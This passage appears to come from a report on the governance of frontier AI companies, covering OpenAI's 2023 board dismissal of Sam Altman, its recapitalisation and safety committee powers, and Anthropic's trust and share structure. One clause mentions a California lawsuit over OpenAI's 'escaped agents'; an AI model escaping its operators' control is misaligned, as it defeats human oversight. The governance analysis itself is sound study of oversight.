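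President Trump told foreign leaders on November 19, 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported, though he also said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. A strong federal law looks unlikely while he holds that view. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, much would again depend on whether the companies' directors were willing and able to overrule their chief executives.

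## Can a board remove its chief executive? OpenAI in November 2023

Dismissing the chief executive is the strongest power that mission guardians have, and guardians at a frontier AI company have used it only once. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman. Four days later, it agreed to take him back.

### Four votes out of six

The board had six members that morning. Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chair, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The outsiders held no equity in OpenAI, according to the announcement OpenAI (2023) published that day.

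The directors had about as much legal authority as a board can have. They elected and removed one another, and through the nonprofit they controlled the capped-profit company that did the work. As far as Fried and Reiter could tell, the directors had no obligation except to the mission. Microsoft owned 49% of the capped-profit company and had committed up to $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

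Finding the votes was harder, because if Altman and Brockman stuck together, all four other directors had to agree. Sutskever later testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". He gave this testimony in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

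Even then the majority was shaky. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought that publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported removing her or asking her to leave.

After Sutskever discussed his complaints with the three outside directors, they asked him for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning his executives against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever thought Altman should be fired. He sent the memo to the outside directors as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

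### From Friday to Tuesday

At noon on Friday, Altman joined a video call and learned that he had lost his job and his board seat. The directors also removed Brockman as chair. They wanted him to stay at the company, but he resigned. They named Murati interim chief executive and told Microsoft only minutes before the public. Their announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples. Three more people resigned that day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

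Microsoft publicly backed Murati and privately pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital, a venture firm that had invested in OpenAI, and other investors also campaigned for his return. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. One director, whom Sutskever's deposition identifies as Toner, replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think this was such a case.

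That weekend the directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed it. He opposed the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, and Toner as the most supportive. By his account, Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, were excited about it but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. This is one witness's memory of events two years earlier, but if it is right, the directors had dismissed Altman without settling who would run the company in the long term.

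Murati, meanwhile, was trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team, with colleagues from OpenAI joining them.

On Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Murati also signed, and her name came first, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article about Karen Hao's book on OpenAI. Shear, the board's choice, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

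Under the settlement, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, the journalist says the departing directors had also demanded an outside investigation as a condition of leaving.

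### What investors could do and what employees could do

No investor could outvote the directors or reverse their decision. Investors could withhold money, and Microsoft could also offer jobs.

Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to resign much more believable, because they could leave together and keep working for Altman. If seven hundred people had resigned separately, they would have lost their pay and their colleagues, and many would have reconsidered.

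It also made holding out less attractive to the directors. If the staff had scattered, OpenAI's work would probably have slowed, and a director who thought the company was becoming dangerous might have accepted that. But if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the board would have kept legal control of a company with almost no employees, while the staff could have continued similar research at an ordinary corporation where the nonprofit's directors had no authority.

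But only the employees could carry out the threat. Microsoft's offer would have mattered little if only a few dozen people had wanted to accept it. Nobody knows how many would have left, since signing a letter is much easier than changing employers, particularly once nine in ten colleagues have signed.

Investors also had financial influence over the staff. Prospective buyers of employees' shares were pulling out while Altman was gone. The share sale after his return valued the company at $80 billion, which shows how much was at stake, but it's hard to tell how many people this influenced. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity. At the trial in May 2026, he said he had signed the employees' letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). He still owned a stake when he gave his deposition, and his lawyer would not let him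 say what it had been worth.

The directors made the situation worse by saying so little. Their evidence was in a memo that almost nobody had seen, so employees had to judge the dismissal from a short announcement. Employees heard more from Altman and Brockman. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that directors received reports of the two men phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

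### What the outside review found

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024, when Altman also regained his board seat.

The review attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust between him and the old board. It found that the directors had not acted out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the company's pace, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners.

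WilmerHale concluded that the November 17 announcement had accurately stated the old board's reasons, and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. Taylor added that they had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). But the firm also found that they had hurried, warned no key stakeholders, made no full inquiry and given Altman no chance to answer their concerns. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without proving that it had to.

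The review should be read with some caution. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* reports that Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back, interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale. OpenAI never published the full report. Farrow contrasts this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which ran to hundreds of published pages. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, though he was too far removed to assess the investigation. Some findings in the summary favor the old board, which counts against the idea that it was written simply to clear Altman.

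### What witnesses said under oath

Musk's lawsuit produced much more detail. Toner testified that there was no single cause for Altman's removal. She described a pattern in his "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, and said that he had manipulated board processes and that two of his senior managers had complained about him. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes her list.

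One of her examples was ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released almost a year before the dismissal. Reports differ on how the board found out. Daily Journal reported that the board learned of the launch on social media (*OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026), while Slashdot reported that Toner first heard when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Altman did not tell the board in either account.

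Murati complained that Altman would tell one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also gave the most specific evidence connected with safety. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip OpenAI's internal safety board. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

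Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo, so the outside directors probably knew of the allegation before they voted. But the memo doesn't corroborate Murati's account, because Sutskever heard the story from her. He never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. He did not know whether the model had eventually gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

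Much of Sutskever's memo relied on secondhand information. It alleged that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another OpenAI executive, and he did not check it with that executive. The memo also suggested people for the board to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he did not say that the accusations were false.

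Altman disputes claims that he is dishonest. When Musk's lawyer asked him at trial whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Few of these witnesses are neutral. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies. Sutskever also had a reason to go easy on OpenAI, since he owned part of it and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. Dario Amodei, who runs a direct competitor, had also written critical notes about Altman while at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation that drew on those notes and on Sutskever's memo. Still, several people who had worked closely with Altman made much the same complaint, and Sutskever and Amodei wrote theirs down before they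 had competing companies.

The review may well be right that product safety did not cause the dismissal, since no witness testified to a fight over whether a particular model was too dangerous to release. But a board can't oversee safety if it can't rely on what its chief executive tells it. McCauley made this connection herself, testifying to growing doubts about whether the board's oversight was meaningful at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher.

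### Three ways to read the case

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power was useless without the staff | The board had the right to dismiss Altman, yet a threat by 700 of 770 employees helped bring him back within days | The directors won an outside investigation, kept D'Angelo on the board and kept Altman off it for over three months |
| The board had real power and used it badly | It made no full inquiry, gave staff no examples and chose an interim chief executive who wanted Altman back | Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than anyone, and both signed the letter |
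| The case says little about safety | The review found that product safety was not the reason | The memo apparently included a complaint about safety review, and McCauley tied her distrust to safety |

The evidence that the board acted badly is the most direct, because some of it comes from Sutskever, a director who voted for the dismissal. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Fear of a leak partly excuses the haste, because if he was right that Altman would have stopped the discussions, a long inquiry with many interviews could have failed before any vote. But the directors no longer needed secrecy once they had announced the dismissal, and they could have given their reasons that afternoon.

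Murati's conduct gives some reason to doubt that an explanation would have worked. She had discussed removing Altman with Sutskever "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and had supplied most of the evidence, yet she worked for his return almost at once. She told a conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise. The Chinese report of her remarks, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), adds that Toner remembered her as waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, found that Murati's documents mostly make her own story more confusing.

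An employee could believe the accusations and still want Altman back, because by then the alternative seemed to be losing the company. The letter therefore doesn't show whether the staff thought he was honest. For the same reason, publishing the memo on Monday would probably have been too late. Publishing it on Friday, before the resignations and the Microsoft offer, might have persuaded more people to wait, but its many unchecked secondhand claims would have given Altman plenty to attack.

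The directors' legal power gave them some leverage in the negotiation, but not enough to keep Altman out. They could have refused to resign, and nobody had the votes to force them out. They gave way because they, or enough of them, would not accept the likely result of refusing. Better preparation would have improved their chances but not solved the underlying problem, which was that the staff could leave and had somewhere to go.

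The case is poor evidence about how employees would react if guardians halted a dangerous model, because nobody asked them to accept a halt. It is better evidence about whether guardians can replace the person they depend on for information. Fried and Reiter, drawing mainly on press reports, think safety was at least part of the directors' motive, but this point holds whether or not they are right.

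A board that tried again would need a successor who knew the reasons for the removal and would stand by them, and probably the support of some senior researchers. It would have to approach these people before the vote, and any of them could tell the chief executive.

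## Does the nonprofit still control OpenAI?

The nonprofit whose board dismissed Altman in 2023 controlled everything OpenAI did. In 2024, OpenAI planned to end that control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still chooses every director of the commercial company, but it controls less than it used to.

### From a charity to a capped-profit company

In a May 2015 email, Altman suggested that if AI was coming anyway, somebody other than Google should build it first. He proposed a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world and the people working on it would get "startup-like compensation if it works". OpenAI's founders announced the nonprofit that December and described it as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Not For Private Gain (2025) collected these statements in its April 2025 open letter to the attorneys general of California and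 Delaware.

In 2019 the founders created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investment. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the OpenAI Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. The Charter is a published statement of principles, not a certificate of incorporation. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The nonprofit also reserved the right to govern any AGI the company built.

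When asked at the time why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation, Greg Brockman replied that it had needed to "custom-write rules", including capped returns and full control for the nonprofit. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation six years later, without the caps and with less control for the nonprofit.

### What the profit cap was worth

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. An early investor who put in $10 million, for example, could receive at most $1 billion. She would keep all of her share of the profits if it came to $400 million, but if it came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive the $2 billion above her cap.

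The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, which was the case its founders had in mind. Altman said in 2021 that with very powerful AI systems "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely".

In the recapitalisation, the nonprofit exchanged a reported stake of about 2%, plus its claim on everything above the caps, for 26% of the company. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps, so the table below assumes they would all have taken effect once the company had produced $1 trillion for its owners. The table leaves out the Foundation's warrant for extra shares and any later dilution.

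| Total produced for owners | Nonprofit's share under the old terms | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these assumptions, the Foundation does better under the new terms until OpenAI has produced about $1.3 trillion, and worse after that. A higher total cap would raise this threshold proportionally. The Foundation gets much more money under the new terms in outcomes that investors would consider excellent, but it gave up most of the money it would have received if one company captured an enormous share of the world's wealth, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

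### The plan to end nonprofit control

Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have kept some shares and run charitable programmes while the company governed itself. Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review that October after news of a restructuring. She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the restructuring, according to Delaware News. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

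Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included legal experts and former OpenAI employees, asked Jennings and California's Rob Bonta to stop the plan. It cited OpenAI's articles of incorporation, under which the nonprofit exists to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court held that the people who run a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance it. An act that clearly threatens that purpose is outside their powers, even if directors with no personal interest approve it. The coalition argued that giving up control of a leading AGI developer was such an act.

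Paying the nonprofit more would not have met this objection. The coalition thought no sum would buy the nonprofit as much influence over AGI as it would give up, and OpenAI was proposing to spend the money on health care, education and science. Those are good causes, but a charity has to use its assets for the purpose it received them for.

The coalition also objected that the attorneys general would lose their authority over whoever decided how to build and release AGI, leaving enforcement to shareholders. Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that nonprofit control and profit caps kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and the coalition asked why he now considered them obstacles.

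OpenAI's answer is that investors required conventional shares. This is somewhat persuasive, since controlling a company that had fallen far behind would do little for the nonprofit's mission. But it justifies removing the caps on investors' returns better than it justifies taking away the nonprofit's right to choose directors.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office says this followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The coalition had won its main demand, although OpenAI still intended to remove the caps.

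### A substantial improvement on a bad plan

After the recapitalisation closed, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions that the two attorneys general had obtained. The coalition called the outcome "a substantial improvement" but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Both judgments are reasonable, because the outcome improves on the 2024 plan but leaves the nonprofit with less than it had before.

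| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing beyond its votes as a shareholder | Appointments to the company's board, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | The company, by default | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
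| Will OpenAI stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI? | Yes, under the OpenAI Charter | No promise | Yes, under the OpenAI Charter |
| Who gets profits above the caps? | The nonprofit | Shareholders | Shareholders |

The limit on the mission's priority matters because many decisions that affect safety don't look like safety decisions. For example, directors deciding whether to lobby against a law requiring outside testing would have to consider only the mission if they treated this as a safety issue, but could also weigh the cost to shareholders if they treated it as government relations. The coalition regretted that the attorneys general had not extended the mission-only rule to lobbying.

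In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office called readopting the Charter one of the key concessions. But the promise is weaker than it looks, because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where the coalition thinks it would have to be to bind the company, and because OpenAI would decide whether a rival's values and safety practices qualified.

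### What California and Delaware can enforce

The California Attorney General (2025) set out the state's terms in a memorandum that OpenAI signed, and Delaware obtained similar terms. These terms are much more specific than a duty to balance interests, but several depend on documents the public cannot see.

The Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds a special class of shares, called Class N. Only the Foundation's board can give up these shares, and it would have to justify doing so under its duties to the mission. Investors therefore cannot take control from the Foundation.

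The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the business, or create most new kinds of shares that carry a vote on directors.

The Foundation can remove the company's directors, but so can other shareholders. The company's certificate of incorporation allows shareholders to remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain.

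This was a difficult vote to win in October 2025. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have had to support it. Employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47%, so they could not have reached two-thirds without Microsoft's 27%. The Foundation would also have chosen the replacement. The vote will become easier to win if the Foundation's percentage shrinks, either because the company issues new shares or the Foundation sells some to pay for its grants.

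The company's directors may consider only the mission on any issue that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides, but the memorandum doesn't define which issues count as safety and security.

The committee must have "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, "consistent with current practice" before the recapitalisation. OpenAI recorded the committee's powers in a board resolution of September 15, 2024, which Not For Private Gain has asked it to publish. A separate contract between the Foundation and the company implements the approval right. OpenAI must give Bonta the contract but doesn't have to publish it. Outsiders who don't know the earlier practice can't tell how strong the right is.

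**Information and staff.** The Foundation may use the company's research, models and employees for free, as far as it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, its board decides. This could be one of the more useful terms, because the committee could ask engineers to repeat a safety test instead of relying on the chief executive's summary. But the engineers would still work for the company and might hesitate to embarrass it. Not For Private Gain calls for the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts, since part-time directors can't supervise thousands of employees alone.

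The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its own special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The period doesn't start until the notice includes all the material facts, and Bonta may hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The clause gives him time to object but no veto, so he would have to go to court if OpenAI went ahead anyway.

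Changes to the committee's authority also require advance notice, but there is no minimum notice period. Bonta's office can meet senior company staff every quarter and some of the Foundation's directors twice a year.

The memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it. A future attorney general could therefore agree to release OpenAI, but OpenAI cannot leave on its own. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach, so a judge would have to decide what OpenAI must do. Bonta also made his decision not to object conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, and he reserved his other legal rights.

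Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", but neither state is known to have sued under these terms. Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit over OpenAI's escaped agents relies on other laws.

### How a release decision reaches the committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 describes how the company decides whether to release a frontier model:

1. Staff test the model and send a report on its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body.
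2. If the model has reached a dangerous threshold, the group also examines a report on the planned safeguards. It can ask for more tests, recommend release or recommend stronger safeguards.
3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk.
4. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand more information. "Where necessary", the board may reverse the decision or order a different course.

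The chief executive dominates the first three steps. He or his designate appoints the advisory group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the group. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The committee is therefore the first body in the process not appointed by the chief executive, although Altman sits on the Foundation's board.

When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its four leaders, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it became an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

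The framework and the memorandum describe the committee's role differently. If the committee has to approve a release, the company must hold the model back until it agrees, but if the committee has the power to reverse decisions instead, the company can release the model unless somebody objects in time. The difference matters a lot for a model that can find and exploit software flaws, because attackers could do a lot of damage in the few days before a reversal.

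California's phrase "effective approval right" suggests that the committee must agree first. But that right has to match the practice before the recapitalisation, and the framework from that period describes a review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and Europe, didn't settle the question, because in May 2026 it still referred readers to the older framework for details of how OpenAI approves releases.

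Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, made the question more urgent. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified it as the first model to reach "Critical", the framework's highest level, for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update its rules before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting them two weeks before Astra's classification.

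Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, says that the committee makes the final decision on releasing models such as Astra. If so, the committee allowed the release of the most dangerous model OpenAI had yet classified. This may have been a sound decision, since OpenAI added stronger safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the committee would refuse a release. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents when the article appeared.

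### Two boards with mostly the same people

When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 the Foundation added two finance executives, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its own board only.

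If nobody has left in the meantime, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now sit on both boards. Removing a company director by a simple majority of the Foundation's board would take six votes. Even if Kolter and Christiano, the two who are not on both boards, agreed, they would have to persuade four others to remove a fellow company director.

OpenAI says it arranged the boards this way "to avoid fragmented governance". A reasonable argument for this is that directors who attend the company's meetings know more about what it is doing, while a completely separate Foundation board might know very little.

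A person who sits on both boards has different duties on each. She balances the mission against shareholders' returns when setting prices as a director of the company, but must put the mission first when judging, as a director of the Foundation, whether the company's board is doing its job. California's remedy is annual training, which outside lawyers give together with the company's own chief compliance officer.

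Not For Private Gain warns that if most of these directors became loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's right to appoint and remove them would be "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission. That right would mostly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

It may be better to give more of the Foundation's directors the role that Kolter has. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, but he has no vote and owes no duty to shareholders. This change would preserve most of the access to information that OpenAI uses to justify the overlap.

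Christiano is also a nonvoting observer on the company's board and has joined Kolter's committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He kept a post at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has agreed to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

Christiano's views make him an unlikely choice for anyone seeking a compliant director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave rough personal estimates of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI, putting it at about 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and listed slowing development among the things companies could do about it.

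Adding one well-known critic can also make a committee look stronger without changing its decisions. Christiano said his joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He joined after Astra's release, so the decision to release it can't be used to judge his influence.

Christiano's appointment came about seven weeks before a deadline that both states had set. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors who did not sit on the company's board, and Christiano became the second. California's version refers to a "current" director, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the company's. Delaware's wording supports the looser reading, that a new appointee is enough. Not For Private Gain had hoped, among other things, that OpenAI would appoint a new person with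 expertise in AI safety.

### Musk's lawsuit and the prospect of a listing

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund the nonprofit, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission for private profit. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, as Gioino reported. The verdict left the recapitalisation in place, and the two attorneys general remain mainly responsible for enforcing the Foundation's charitable duties.

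A stock-market listing could put more pressure on the structure than the lawsuit did. Quartz (2026) described OpenAI as moving toward a potential public offering when it reported Vélez's and Vince's appointments in July. Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026, but not in later years.

Fried told Fortune in June that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to reopen the 2025 terms to make a listing easier. He added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". OpenAI would need California's written consent to end the memorandum, and would have to deal with Delaware separately. California's consent looks hard to get while Bonta is suing the company. A later attorney general might be more willing, especially if OpenAI offered the state something valuable in return. The company's headquarters and jobs in California already feature prominently in the memorandum.

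OpenAI doesn't obviously need new terms to go public. Anthropic sold shares to the public with its unusual structure in place, and the Foundation's right to appoint directors would survive even if new investors reduced its stake. Investors would probably object most to the rule that directors must ignore investors' returns in safety decisions, and removing that rule would also do the most damage to the mission.

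Gioino reports that OpenAI dropped "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. The change attracted criticism but seems minor by comparison. Fried considers it unimportant because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. The statement of purpose that Not For Private Gain quoted from the nonprofit's 2020 articles did not contain the word either.

### Which powers have been used

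The Foundation still has the sole power to fill seats on the company's board. Its control over what the company releases is much less certain, because it depends on private documents and on directors who have not publicly refused anything.

| Power | How firm is it? | Known use since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the company's directors | Very firm while the Foundation keeps its Class N shares | Yes, in July 2026 |
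| Remove the company's directors | Firm, but a two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove some | None |
| Make directors ignore profit on safety | Firm, though nobody has defined its limits | Outsiders cannot observe it |
| Halt a release | Firm, but it is unclear whether silence counts as approval | None |
| Use the company's staff and models | Firm, by contract | None |
| Sue to enforce the states' terms | Firm, with no fixed penalty | None |
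| Stop competing and assist a careful rival | Weak | None |

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 don't fill the gap in the fourth row, since they stopped training rather than a release. The committee may also have privately delayed models or demanded safeguards. Not For Private Gain calls on Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings to require the committee to record its reasons for each important decision at the time. They could then check whether the committee had considered only the mission. They could also publish how often it had changed the company's plans, without revealing anything about unreleased models.

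## Who can overrule Anthropic's trust?

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic gave its shareholders a way to overrule the body meant to protect its mission, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It kept the terms private for three years, so outsiders could only guess how much power the trust had. Anthropic published the trust agreement on October 26, 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. In the same filing, it described a competing source of power, the co-founders' Class F share.

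### A majority that lasted five weeks

The trustees, who hold no equity in Anthropic, can renew their one-year terms without limit and fill vacancies by majority vote. Under the 2023 design they had to consult the company first, but according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), they must now give advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee.

Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, its president and the board's chair, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", where one holder elects most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the Trust's own power makes Anthropic a controlled company. Anthropic used the exemption to put Amodei on the committee. Trustees who know that she will see a candidate's name before the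 appointment may avoid people she would dislike, even though advance notice isn't a veto.

The trustees were slow to use their right to appoint directors. Their first choice, Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, joined the board in May 2024, about eight months after Anthropic announced the Trust. Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, followed a year later, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joined in early 2026. Since February 2026, the Trust has been able to elect four of the seven directors. It filled the fourth seat on April 14 with Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis.

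Kreps resigned on May 22, ending the majority that directors chosen by the Trust had held for 38 days. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest, which would not be the trustees' fault, but the trustees had not replaced him by October 7. In those months Anthropic was preparing to go public, and by late September its draft filing contained the founders' new share. The Trust's directors may have supported the plan, but if they had opposed it, they would have had three of the six votes.

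Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Lichtenberg lists three others in October 2026: Ben Bernanke, Richard Fontaine and Christopher Stubbs. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it stressed his experience at the National Security Council and the State Department. Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security.

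The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic (2026) had announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining the Trust, but he was no longer a trustee by late October. This much turnover will make it hard for the trustees to learn enough to challenge founders who have run the company since 2021.

### Five classes of stock

Since the November listing, Anthropic has had five kinds of common stock. Two of them consist of a single share.

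| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of general votes, divided among all Class A shares | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | The co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly strategic investors such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
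| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors, with no general vote | No |

Class A stock carries 49.9% of the general votes, so an investor who owned 10% of that stock would have about 5% of the votes. Even if every Class A holder voted the same way, the founders' single share would outvote them. Anthropic warned buyers in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders.

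Amazon and Google have even less say. By Zinner's account, they owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company's stock, respectively, after the offering, but their Class N shares carry no general voting rights. Those shares normally become voting Class A shares if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Any influence the two companies have over Anthropic comes from their contracts with it.

The founders' voting lead is larger than 50.1% to 49.9% because they also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Lichtenberg's figures imply roughly 17 billion shares in total, about a third of them Class N. The seven founders would then hold around 15% of the Class A stock, which adds about seven percentage points to their vote.

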